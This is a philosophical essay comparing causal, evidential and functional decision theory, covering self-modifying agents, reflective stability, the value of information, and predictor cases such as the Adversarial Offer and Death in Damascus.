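The predictor who scans the agent on Tuesday may foresee that she will rewrite herself, and even what she will become. If she were going to turn into an FDT agent on Wednesday, he would most likely have filled her box. She still does not make that change, because she thinks that nothing she does on Wednesday can causally affect the result of Tuesday's scan. She cannot complain here that she was unable to bind herself, since she had complete power over her future choices and used it to make sure she would take both boxes. So even someone who accepts the principle Meacham rejects cannot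 use it to excuse her loss.

So the successor resembles FDT only in problems that begin after the change. If two CDT agents were scanned on the same date and faced the same boxes, but one had rewritten herself before the scan and the other after it, the first would take one box and the second would take both. An FDT agent asks what depends on her decision function, and the date she adopted FDT doesn't affect the answer. The successor is a version of CDT that chooses whole policies, with the day of the change as its fixed starting point.

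Soares and Fallenstein also give an example in which an agent will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under CDT, an agent that can rewrite itself before the copying should become a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2 instead of 1. If the agent can rewrite itself only after the copying, CDT recommends that each copy stay as it is. Each reasons that its own change would not affect the other, and that it would get 1 less by cooperating whatever the other did. Since the agent's preferences are the same in both cases, Soares and Fallenstein infer that preferences alone do not determine which choice is best, and that one also needs a method of imagining the alternatives.

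Their harshest case is "retro blackmail". A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can use it to predict the system perfectly. He can release a computer virus that will cost him and the system at least $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. Before he decides, the system has a chance to patch itself so that it would refuse. The patch looks obviously worthwhile, because he would foresee it from the original code and leave the system alone.

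A CDT system reasons that he is consulting its original code, which it can no longer change. If he releases the virus, a patched system would lose $150 million and an unpatched one would lose $100 million, so a system certain that he would release it might pay $49 million to avoid the patch. It would have declined the patch even before he obtained the code, because the original code was already fixed.

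Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers of an AI system cannot rely on it to repair a faulty decision theory by itself. A commenter on Soares's post explains that a self-improving agent uses its current theory to decide which changes count as improvements, so agents with different starting theories need not converge on the same one.

### Contracts that an EDT agent would sign

An EDT agent takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem without any contract. She would also take one box after both scans and expect $1,980,000, as an FDT agent would, so the two-scan example counts against CDT alone.

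EDT agents want to bind themselves when they expect to learn something that will change their minds. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent who had not yet looked would pay up to $979,010 for a contract to leave the $1,000 beside a full box. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a contract to pay the driver has the same value to a woman still in the desert. CDT agents want these contracts too, but for them the offer expires earlier:

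| Time of the offer in the transparent problem | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor studies her | signs | signs |
| After he studies her, before she looks | refuses | signs |
| After she sees a full box | refuses | refuses |

In the middle row, the EDT agent treats her signature as evidence that the prediction already made is favorable, assuming the predictor could foresee that she would sign. A CDT agent thinks the signature comes too late to help. An FDT agent doesn't need the contract, because she would leave the $1,000 anyway.

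Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is also unstable under self-modification, for similar reasons. An EDT agent who rewrote herself would not become an FDT agent either. Her successor would judge policies by what she knew when she made the change. If she had already learned that a coin had landed tails, her successor would not pay a predictor who would have rewarded such payments if the coin had landed heads. Unlike this successor, an FDT agent disregards even the observations that came before the change. She also ignores correlations that do not run through her decision function, such as the one between smoking and the lesion.

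### Whether a theory of rationality must endorse itself

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, but some causal decision theorists see no need for this. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess, in a 2004 paper on Newcomb's problem, and James Joyce, in a 2015 conversation, accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time. On this view, an agent can be right to want a contract on Monday and right to regret it on Friday, because signing it causes the box to be filled, while taking only one box on Friday has no effect on what the box contains.

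Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they prefer to keep the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of how to act endorses. They concede that CDT deserves some credit because agents who follow it can recognise its flaws. This argument is weak because Burgess and Joyce can use the word differently, and they need not agree that such an agent has found a flaw in CDT. A CDT agent who signs the contract has found something profitable to do on Monday, but she has not changed her view of which act would be better on Friday.

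Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, applies a different test of consistency, and CDT does better on it. He proposes that someone who can tell in advance that she will wish she had chosen differently is not fully rational. In his example, Mary types her choice into a computer, then sees what is in the boxes before anyone carries out her instruction. The opaque box holds $10 or nothing, the other box holds $1, and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Arntzenius assumes that Mary doesn't completely trust her memory of what she typed, so both choices still have some probability after she looks. If she follows EDT, she values taking one box at $9 and taking both at $2 before looking, but she knows that after looking she will prefer both by $1, whatever she finds. If she follows CDT, she prefers both boxes before and after looking.

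An FDT agent also keeps the same preference throughout, though hers is for one box, because seeing the contents does not change her comparison of outputs. So only EDT is inconsistent on this test. CDT passes because the test compares two judgements of the same act, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare a judgement about signing a contract with a later judgement about taking a box. But Arntzenius criticises CDT for other problems, in which an agent regrets any decision as soon as she has made it. A causal decision theorist therefore cannot defend the theory solely on the ground that it avoids regret.

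Derek Parfit gave a more direct reason to doubt that a theory must endorse itself. Borrowing an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, he imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so he no longer responds to threats and the robber gains nothing by making them. Parfit argued that taking the drug is rational even though what the man does under its influence is not. If he is right, the correct theory may sometimes advise people to stop following it.

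A supporter of FDT can answer that the drug is useful only because the robber expects a sane man to give in. If sane people refused such demands, and robbers knew it, nobody would need the drug. But this answer depends on robbers being able to tell that a calm man would refuse, which is harder than seeing that a man is raving. If they could not tell, an FDT agent might take the drug as well, and Parfit's point would then apply to FDT too.

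MacAskill's global CDT handles such cases by evaluating acts and dispositions separately, so the best disposition can produce an act that is not the best. Utilitarians have long accepted something similar. Someone who learns that utilitarianism is true may start treating people as means to an end, and so do less good than before. That would give her a reason not to think about the theory all day, but it would not show that the theory was false.

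He applies this to the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person, given that others may be able to tell what sort of person one is, cooperates. He rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" for such behaviour because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational. He reads FDT as closer to rule-consequentialism, which judges rules by their results and acts by whether they conform to the best rules.

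Supporters of FDT reply that Soares and Fallenstein offer their idealised theory as a definition of the best decision, against which designers can measure practical methods. They say outright that nobody could run it as a procedure. It is therefore a standard for choices, like CDT, and a proper rival to it. Supporters also argue that MacAskill's distinction fails to recover FDT's payoffs. If a causal decision theorist evaluates dispositions by their effects, then on Wednesday the best disposition is the successor's, which still loses $979,000 on Tuesday's scan.

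In Parfit's hitchhiker, MacAskill holds that the woman at the cash machine is right to be trustworthy but wrong to pay. If she were the sort of person who acted on the second judgement, the driver would probably have detected it and left her in the desert. So to benefit from being trustworthy, she must not act on a verdict that MacAskill considers correct. He can accept this, just as a utilitarian can accept that people should not always deliberate as utilitarians. But someone who wants to use a theory of choice to make decisions, or to build a machine that makes them, will find it a poor result, and self-endorsement matters only to people who want a theory for that purpose.

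*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, that the behaviour FDT recommends comes from a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. The woman could then pay because her earlier self needed her to, without changing her view of which act has the better effects. This makes paying easier to accept but gives up the claim that CDT is wrong about what maximises expected utility.

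### How stable FDT is

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT is, "so far as we know", reflectively stable in fair problems. A decision theory is reflectively stable if its followers would not choose to replace it. Suppose an FDT agent sees that the large transparent box is full, and she has a pill that would turn her into a CDT agent for the afternoon. If her decision function returned "take the pill", she would then take both boxes, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that and left the large box empty. Taking the pill is worth no more to her than taking both boxes without it, so she does not take it.

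The reasoning extends to other fair problems if the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning an act for each observation. Another theory could only lead her to a different policy, which she could have chosen herself. If she has already picked the best policy, changing her theory cannot improve on it. This holds only if she knows how other people's behaviour depends on her policy, and if thinking does not reduce her payoff.

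Nobody has turned this into a general proof. The theory lacks a formal definition of a fair problem and a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, so it is not yet precise enough for a theorem about all its recommendations. Abram Demski makes a narrower claim in his comments on MacAskill's essay, which is that updateless decision theory is optimal, by the probabilities that define the problem, in single-player games that can be drawn as a tree of choices, chance events and observations. His claim doesn't cover the cases with twins, where FDT differs most from policy-choosing versions of CDT.

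The simpler formula, which picks an output for one observation at a time, is not stable. Suppose two copies of an agent must press different buttons, and one sees a red light while the other sees a green one. An agent using this formula might guess wrongly what her function would return for the other colour, so before the lights came on, she would want to rewrite herself to choose a whole policy, with one button for each colour.

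An agent who chooses policies may still want to change her decision rule when others can't follow her reasoning. In the bargaining game over $10, a player who predicts her opponent perfectly can end up with only $1. Suppose her opponent can't follow her reasoning but could read a simple program that never accepts less than $5. She would gain $4 by visibly replacing herself with that program, even though the payoffs depend only on the numbers the players name. Yudkowsky and Soares count it against causal decision theory that its followers would want to sign a contract before Newcomb's predictor arrives, although the theory itself recommends signing. A supporter of FDT therefore can't easily answer the bargaining example by saying that installing the program is just another act FDT recommends.

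Schwarz challenges the restriction to fair problems with a case he calls "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon gives a million to anyone it believes is disposed to two-box. He thinks this is completely analogous to the original problem. If the demon rewards a disposition to two-box in its own game, an FDT agent takes both boxes there and has no reason to change. If it rewards a disposition to two-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent who considers each problem separately would want to stop being a one-boxer. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this second version as unfair, because it rewards behaviour in a different problem. An agent who chose a single policy for every problem she might meet could handle it without changing her theory, but she would have to work out that policy for her whole life before making any choice.

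The time and effort that reasoning takes are a problem outside such puzzles too. Nobody could carry out FDT's calculations at every moment, so an FDT agent with limited time would replace much of her reasoning with rules of thumb. If a theory endorses its own use only when it recommends that people actually run its calculations, FDT fails the test in ordinary life, as its rivals do. Yudkowsky and Soares could require only that the theory endorse itself as the standard for choosing those rules. A defender of CDT would then ask why CDT can't serve as a standard in the same way.

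Even complete stability would not single out FDT. The CDT agent's successor is also stable, because she judges any further change from Wednesday's position, and from there she is already choosing correctly. Alphabetical decision theory, which picks the option that comes first alphabetically, endorses itself whenever the options are "keep" and "switch". FDT's supporters prefer their theory to the successor because it earns $1,980,000 instead of $1,001,000, which is the argument from utility again. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that utility takes priority over stability.

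FDT's stability also does not reassure someone who already rejects its advice. In MacAskill's Bomb case, an FDT agent who expects to burn if she takes Left would still refuse a pill that turned her into a CDT agent. She reasons that if she were willing to swallow it, the predictor would have put a bomb in Left in nearly every case.

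## The argument from the value of information

An EDT agent who is about to face transparent boxes would pay for a contract that stopped her from taking the $1,000 beside a full box. A blindfold would work almost as well, and Yudkowsky and Soares count her willingness to pay for one as evidence against EDT. They say it is a commonplace of economics that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off, and that FDT agents meet this standard.

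### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent who can look at some evidence for free before choosing should expect to do at least as well by looking first as by choosing straight away. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson had anticipated the proof in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had also done so in an unpublished note.

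In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a bet that pays the agent $1 if a racehorse wins and loses her $1 if it doesn't. Suppose she gives the horse a 40 per cent chance. The bet is worth 0.4 × $1 − 0.6 × $1 = −$0.20, so she stays out and gets nothing. A tipster then offers her a free forecast. She thinks he is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse has a 70 per cent chance if he forecasts a win and a 10 per cent chance if he forecasts a loss. If he forecasts a win, the bet is worth $0.40 and she makes it. Otherwise she stays out. Listening is therefore worth 0.5 × $0.40 = $0.20 to her. With a worse tipster, whose forecasts moved the chance only to 45 or 35 per cent, she would stay out whatever he said, so listening would leave her no better or worse off.

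In general, if *e* stands for something she might find out,

$$\sum_{e} P(e)\,\max_{a} E[u(a)\mid e]\;\ge\;\max_{a}\sum_{e} P(e)\,E[u(a)\mid e]$$

On the left she looks first and picks the best act for each finding, while on the right she picks one act to cover every finding. Ahmed and Salow compare her to a government that wants to maximise the country's total income. Choosing the best tax regime for each American state separately can't produce a lower total than choosing the best single regime for the whole country.

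The proof uses the same probabilities and payoffs to compare looking with not looking, so looking must not change either. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes suspense. A free plot summary that named the villain would spoil the novel, and she would be right to refuse it. The proof also requires that the agent expect to revise her beliefs properly and then maximise expected utility.

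A predictor can make these conditions fail even when looking doesn't spoil anyone's enjoyment. If he fills a box based on what he predicts the agent will do after she looks, then whether she looks is correlated with what is in the box.

### Which prediction makes a blindfold worth buying

Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor fills the large box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The value of the blindfold depends on how she treats an agent who can't see the boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain.

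Suppose the predictor takes the blindfold into account and predicts what the agent will do while wearing it. A blindfolded EDT agent then faces the original Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold, she would take both boxes on seeing a full one, so she expects $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. In Schwarz's reverse case, "Newcomb Revelation", the boxes are the ordinary ones, and someone offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box. The predictor knew about the offer and allowed for the agent's response, so an EDT agent declines to look.

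But suppose the predictor asks only what the agent would do if she saw a full box, whether or not she ever sees one. An EDT agent knows that she would take both. The large box is almost certainly empty, and covering her eyes is no evidence to the contrary, so she takes both boxes blindfolded as well and expects the same $11,000. She would pay nothing for the blindfold. (If she were unsure how she would react to a full box, she might treat her restraint while blindfolded as a sign of restraint in general, and the blindfold would regain some value.)

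So the argument requires a predictor who foresees the blindfold. It also counts only against EDT, because a CDT agent takes both boxes and expects $11,000 whether or not she can see them.

### Paying not to hear about an offer

Yudkowsky has claimed elsewhere that CDT agents, too, will pay not to know all sorts of things. His example is paying not to be told about an "Adversarial Offer", a sale devised by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In this sale, a CDT agent buys a box although she could foresee the day before that she would lose $0.25 on average. In their extension, she pays the seller $0.20 the day before to cancel the sale, which saves her an expected $0.05.

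Calling off a sale is different from not hearing about it, so to test Yudkowsky's claim, suppose the offer comes in a sealed envelope that must be opened before anyone can accept. If the agent is sure the envelope holds the offer, opening it is worth −$0.25 to her and leaving it sealed is worth nothing, so she would pay up to $0.25 to have it taken away. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it holds the offer and that otherwise it is blank, she would pay up to 2.5 cents. The claim is correct, but it doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which compares choosing from the same acts with and without information. Opening the envelope adds a new act, buying.

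Schwarz gives a case without this complication. A psychologist works out which of two boxes, black or white, the agent would take if she had no evidence favouring either, and puts $1 in that box. A bystander who saw where the money went passes her a note naming the box, and she is 90 per cent confident that the note is true. If she picks a box without reading the note, she gets $1. If she reads it, she will take the box it names and expect $0.90. So a CDT agent would pay up to ten cents not to read an honest and fairly reliable note.

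She can easily avoid the loss by making up her mind before reading the note. If she decides on black, say, she can be confident that the money is in the black box, and a note naming the white one won't change her mind. The case is a problem for CDT only when the agent doesn't know what she would have chosen without the note. An agent who chooses a policy settles that at the start by deciding to take the black box whatever the note says.

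### Why a policy-chooser can afford to look

Ahmed and Salow think that "look before you leap" is less secure than it sounds, and they instead defend a weaker principle, which they call Conditionality. They argue that a rational agent will let her act depend on the answer to any question whenever she can do so freely. "Depend" includes the trivial case where she does the same thing whatever the answer is. She therefore keeps every option she had without the answer, and adding options cannot lower the value of the best one.

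For example, in the transparent Newcomb problem, a blindfolded agent can take only the large box or take both. If the predictor takes the blindfold into account, taking only the large box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. An agent who can see could ignore what she sees and follow either plan, for the same amounts. She also has two plans that depend on what she sees. Taking only the large box if it is full and taking the $1,000 if it is empty is worth $990,010. Doing the opposite is worth $10,010. Her best plan is therefore worth $10 more than the blindfolded agent's best plan, so an FDT agent would pay up to $10 to *remove* a blindfold.

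An EDT agent who can see has the same four plans in principle, but she chooses again after looking, and by then she prefers to take both boxes. She pays for the blindfold because she cannot rely on herself to follow the best plan.

Policies can protect an agent even when nobody is predicting her. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of sixty directions. A glance narrows its position only to within one step, so an agent who glances when it points to 53 can't rule out 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so her evidence favours "even" by two to one. Someone sells two kinds of ticket for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the number is even and the other paying $1 if it is odd. After a glance, the agent always buys the losing ticket. She can't correct for this, because she can't tell which three positions her glance has left open. A CDT or EDT agent who foresees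 this would pay up to 60 cents not to look at the clock. An agent who decides beforehand to buy neither ticket, and sticks to it, can look without losing money. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the example relies on a disputed view of perception, on which people can have evidence without knowing what it is.

The guarantee has a condition of its own. Other people must treat an agent who sees something and ignores it in the same way as one who never saw it. The predictor who asks only about a full box that the agent can see does not do this:

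| Agent | Eyes open | Blindfolded, if the predictor allows for it | Blindfolded, if the predictor asks only about a visible full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| EDT | $11,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT | $990,010 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

If the FDT agent can see that the box is full, she has to leave the $1,000 beside it, because the predictor checks whether she would. If she is blindfolded, she can take both boxes without affecting the prediction. She then expects 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is $990 more than she expects when she can see, so she would pay up to $990 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theorists "do not assign negative expected value to information", but on the literal wording of their own problem, this agent does.

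A supporter of FDT can answer that this blindfold hides the boxes but also lets the agent act in a situation where nobody has predicted what she will do. That answer seems fair. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor puts $2 in a white box if she expects the agent not to look out of a window, and $1 in a black box if she expects the agent to look. An FDT agent does not look, and neither would almost anyone else, because the predictor in effect charges $1 for looking.

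But an EDT agent can defend her own use of a blindfold in the same way. By her standards, the large box is probably full if she takes it without looking and probably empty if she looks. Looking is therefore not free for her, and refusing to look doesn't violate Good's theorem. To show that she is irrational, Yudkowsky and Soares need a broader principle, that a rational agent never pays to avoid information even when a predictor's behaviour is tied to whether she has it, but FDT agents violate that principle too.

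### Whether she really uses what she learns

A critic may think that FDT agents avoid being harmed by information for the wrong reason. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an FDT agent who sees a full box learns that taking both boxes would bring her exactly $1,000 more, but she still takes only the one. Schwarz calls FDT's advice here "insane". An agent who ignored all information would also never be harmed by it, but she would never benefit from it either. The objection is stronger in MacAskill's Bomb case, because seeing a bomb in the Left box is about as useful as information can be, and the FDT agent still takes Left.

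Defenders reply that she does use information, and usually in the same way as everyone else. She listens to the tipster and bets when he forecasts a win. In the transparent problem, she takes the $1,000 if the large box is empty. She responds to evidence differently only where someone else's behaviour depends on how she would respond to it, and in those cases it is the usual response that makes her worse off for having the evidence.

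EDT's treatment of Bomb gives this reply some unexpected support. Suppose an EDT agent has not yet looked in the boxes, and the predictor takes into account whether she will wear a blindfold. If she wears one, she will take Left for free, with a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning. If she looks, she will pay $100 to take Right. Unless burning is worse for her than losing 10²⁶ dollars, she would pay nearly $100 for the blindfold and then take Left. The FDT agent also takes Left, but without paying for a blindfold.

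This argument will not persuade someone who judges the choice after the facts are known. Such a person thinks the EDT agent acts sensibly both in avoiding a sight that would cost her money and in keeping away from the bomb if she sees it by accident.

### What the argument adds

Yudkowsky and Soares base this argument on the argument from utility, and they describe the FDT agent's attitude to information as a side effect of her acting as she would have precommitted to act. The figures support this, since the most an EDT agent would pay for the blindfold is the difference between what one-boxers and two-boxers earn.

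In one respect, the argument weakens the case from payoffs. An EDT agent who can shut her eyes for free gets $990,000, only $10 less than the FDT agent. The FDT agent does much better in the transparent problem only when the EDT agent can't avoid looking or has to pay heavily not to look.

The argument does add a criticism that an EDT agent can recognise without accepting anyone else's standard of success, because before looking she herself thinks that her later choice would be a bad one. This is the foreseeable change of mind that Arntzenius counts against EDT, and it gives FDT's supporters an objection to a theory that does as well as theirs in the original Newcomb's problem. The argument is weaker against CDT, because a CDT agent has no reason to want the blindfold. It still applies to her in the cases of the envelope and the note, but in the envelope case only because CDT has already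 made her a bad customer.

The argument also does not favour FDT over other theories that choose policies. Conditionality does not refer to decision functions or logical dependence. If the predictor took the blindfold into account, neither a policy-choosing EDT agent nor a CDT agent who judged policies from a time before the prediction would buy it.

The argument from the value of information does not favour every version of FDT. Suppose two copies of an agent win a prize if they press the same button, left or right, and one sees a red light while the other sees a green one. With the lights covered, they have the same input, so they press the same button and win. With the lights on, an agent who uses the simpler formula, which considers one observation at a time, may guess wrongly what she would do if she saw the other colour. If she expected to guess wrongly, she would pay to have the lights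 covered. An agent who chose a single policy covering both colours would press left whichever colour she saw.

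## Predictors who take money from causal decision theorists

Oesterheld and Conitzer designed their Adversarial Offer, the sale in the sealed envelope, to argue directly against CDT. They wanted a problem in which a CDT agent gives up money she could have kept by declining the offer.

In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a two-boxer leaves at least $1,000 richer than she arrived, and she can say that the million was never available to her. It is also hard to make her lose money by charging her to play, because a CDT agent who expects the opaque box to be empty will not pay more than $1,000. Skalse's game shows that followers of every theory miss some gain that a rival theory's followers collect, so a missed gain is weak evidence against any theory. But nobody in that game pays to end up worse off than when she started.

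Oesterheld and Conitzer add a practical reason for caring about voluntary losses. Predictors who give away a million dollars are rare, so someone could follow CDT all her life without ever losing money by two-boxing. But if other people can profit from her choices, they have a reason to look for her.

### The offer, step by step

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy, so if he predicted that she would buy nothing, both boxes contain $3. The buyer and seller both believe that his prediction has a 75 per cent chance of being right. The buyer has no way of choosing at random that the seller could not foresee.

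If she buys a box, there is a 25 per cent chance that it holds $3, so on average she loses $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25) and the seller gains $0.25. An EDT agent makes this calculation for each box and buys nothing. An FDT agent also buys nothing, because she reasons that if her decision function returned "box 1", the seller would probably have predicted that and left box 1 empty.

A CDT agent holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities she gives to the seller having predicted box 1 and box 2, and *p*₀ the probability that he predicted she would buy nothing. Box 1 is full unless he predicted box 1, and box 2 is full unless he predicted box 2, so

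$$P(\text{box 1 full}) + P(\text{box 2 full}) = (p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \ge 1$$

The two probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. By her reckoning, buying that box is worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, while buying nothing is worth $0, so she buys a box.

A causal decision theorist buys a box even though she can see that whichever one she buys will hold only $0.75 on average. A reply in the online discussion *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?* explains that $0.75 is the expected content of a box *given that she takes it*, and a CDT agent does not use that figure to evaluate taking it. She uses the estimate she makes before taking her own choice into account, which for at least one box is $1.50 or more. She could have foreseen that once she had paid, she would treat the purchase as evidence, agree with the seller that the box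 is probably empty, and regret buying it.

The seller can profit with less than 75 per cent accuracy, as long as he predicts better than a coin toss. A CDT agent will buy whenever the prize is more than $2, because half the prize is then more than the $1 price. If the seller's accuracy is ½ + ε, he pays out with probability ½ − ε, so he profits on average if the prize is below $2/(1 − 2ε). This limit is above $2 for any positive ε. With 55 per cent accuracy, for example, he could offer a prize of $2.10. The buyer would expect to gain at least 5 cents, but the seller would pay out only 94.5 cents on average for every dollar he took.

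### Paying to cancel the sale

A causal decision theorist might dispute the word "expected" here, since she and her opponents disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a Dutch book, a set of offers that the agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee she loses money. A perfect predictor could guarantee a loss with the original sale alone, because the box she bought would always be empty. A less accurate seller might try charging her a small fee to undo the purchase, but a buyer who foresaw that she would pay the fee might not buy the box.

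Their solution is to make the extra offer before the sale. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will hold the sale on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The CDT agent knows that she would buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays. She is certain to lose $0.20, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

She disagrees with her later self because CDT treats a person's present act differently from everything else. On Monday, she treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to predict, and she takes account of its correlation with Sunday's prediction. On Tuesday, the purchase is her present act, so she imagines setting it freely, which removes the correlation from her calculation.

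CDT agents also change their minds in Newcomb's problem, but there the predictor studies them in between, which explains the change. In the opt-out case, nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the prediction was already out of the agent's control when she paid.

If anything has gone wrong, it is Tuesday's purchase, not Monday's payment to prevent it. An EDT agent who knew that she would somehow be following CDT on Tuesday would also pay the $0.20, because it would leave her $0.05 better off in expectation.

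### Three appointments with Death

*Cheating Death in Damascus* takes its title from an older problem of the same kind, which Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. In the paper's version, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death committed yesterday to going to the city where he predicted she would be, and his predictions are perfect. She values her life at $1,000.

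Suppose she thinks she will stay with probability *s*. Under CDT, staying is then worth (1 − *s*) × $1,000, because she survives if Death is in Aleppo, and fleeing is worth *s* × $1,000 − $1. If she is 90 per cent confident of staying, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But when she sees that fleeing looks better, she becomes more confident that she will flee, and so more confident that Death is in Aleppo, which makes fleeing look worse.

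James Joyce argues that the CDT agent should keep revising her beliefs until the two options have equal expected value. That happens when 1,000(1 − *s*) = 1,000*s* − 1, so her probability of staying is 0.5005 and her probability of fleeing is 0.4995. Joyce then permits either choice. Arntzenius thinks that CDT has so far settled only what she should believe, not what she should do. On Joyce's view, she may pay a dollar to flee and die in Aleppo when she could have died at home without paying. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be in whichever city her decision function selects, so she stays and saves the dollar.

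In Random Coin, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed published in 2014, the agent stands to lose more than a dollar. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and a stranger offers to sell her a coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she buys it and flips it to choose her city, she has an even chance of surviving. Otherwise, she will certainly die.

A CDT agent does not buy the coin. Whatever she believes about where Death is, the values she assigns to the two cities add up to $1,000, so at least one is worth $500 or more, while the coin is worth ½ × $1,000 − $1 = $499. An FDT agent buys the coin. She also values it at $499, but she values each city at $0 without it, because in each hypothetical Death has gone there too.

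Death on Olympus adds a mountain. Both cities are free to visit, while climbing Mount Olympus costs $1,001. Anyone who dies there gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to the agent. Her payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

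Each city beats the mountain in every column, so climbing is causally dominated. CDT agents go to one of the cities, meet Death and get nothing. An FDT agent compares only the outcomes in which Death has predicted her correctly, which are $0 in either city and $500 on the mountain, so she climbs the mountain.

Levinstein and Soares chose these cases because they expected them to produce more agreement than Newcomb's problem. Random Coin probably does. Death on Olympus, which they present as the more general counterexample, is less helpful because it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In both, an agent does better by choosing a dominated act that a predictor has foreseen. A committed two-boxer can say that Death was already in Aleppo when she went there, and that climbing would have left her a dollar worse off.

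In *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), Gallow defends part of what CDT implies about Death in Damascus. The agent cannot avoid believing that she will die, and he thinks this misleads people into supposing that she cannot avoid dying, which he calls a "fatalistic illusion". If she goes to Aleppo and Death is there, going to Damascus would have saved her. He suggests imagining that a friend has to choose and that you can see where Death is waiting. It will then seem very important that she go to the other city, even though you know she won't.

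Gallow does not think this rescues CDT entirely. The theory's advice still depends on what the agent expects to do, and he finds it odd that an option could stop being permissible just because someone is about to take it.

His test only partly supports buying the random coin. An observer who sees Death in Aleppo would rank Damascus first, the coin second and Aleppo last, so she would never call the coin the best option. But she also knows that without the coin her friend will go to Aleppo, so she would be relieved to see her friend buy it.

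### Whether anyone could make such predictions

Nobody can exploit a CDT agent without being able to predict her, but people are somewhat predictable even when it costs them money. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against humans by 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. They say that unpredictability would be the most convincing defence of CDT if agents really were unpredictable. A causalist could insist that anyone as predictable as these players is not really following CDT. She would then have to say the same of any deterministic computer program whose source code the seller can read, even if it carried out CDT's calculations faithfully.

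In *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation from the London School of Economics, Lu raises this doubt about Ahmed's case, asking how Death could foresee which city the agent will choose but not how the coin will land. Death might extrapolate from her past behaviour, but she has never met him before, and if she had survived many such meetings, she would have good reason to doubt his skill. He might instead simulate her thinking, but Lu argues that this would only get him as far as the tie between the two cities, after which her choice is arbitrary even to her.

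That does not follow, because a choice can feel arbitrary to the person making it and still be predictable to someone else. If some habit or brain state breaks the tie, a complete simulation of her would include it. Only a truly random process would defeat Death, and if she had one, she would already have the coin's protection for free.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper has saved 99 per cent of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker has a gadget that will randomise the direction of her shot but leave her with a small scar. In the first, the goalkeeper watches her muscles as she kicks. CDT recommends the gadget, because using it spoils the information he relies on. In the second, he decides which way to dive when she walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would now give her a scar and no benefit, and that people want to buy Death's coin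 only because they are picturing a case like the first.

But Lu stipulates that the second goalkeeper is as good as the first. If he saves 99 per cent of deliberate shots, a kicker who chooses a side herself scores 1 per cent of the time, while one who uses the gadget scores half the time. Most people would accept the scar to use the gadget. Someone who refuses must either doubt the goalkeeper's record, and so reject the terms of the example, or accept the record but think it irrelevant to her choice.

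A causal decision theorist might grant that such sellers could exist but call them irrelevant, because a theory shouldn't be judged on situations it wasn't meant for. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that their sale closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which supporters of CDT have always thought their theory handles well. Anyone who designs software agents also needs advice for agents whose behaviour other people can predict.

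### Tossing a coin

If the buyer had a coin that the seller could not predict, she could toss it to choose her box. She would then have an even chance of getting the full one, and an expected profit of $0.50. Lu asks why the agent in Damascus should pay a stranger for a coin when she could toss one of her own, or pick a city at random in her head. Levinstein and Soares rule out picking in her head by stipulating that Death can predict it.

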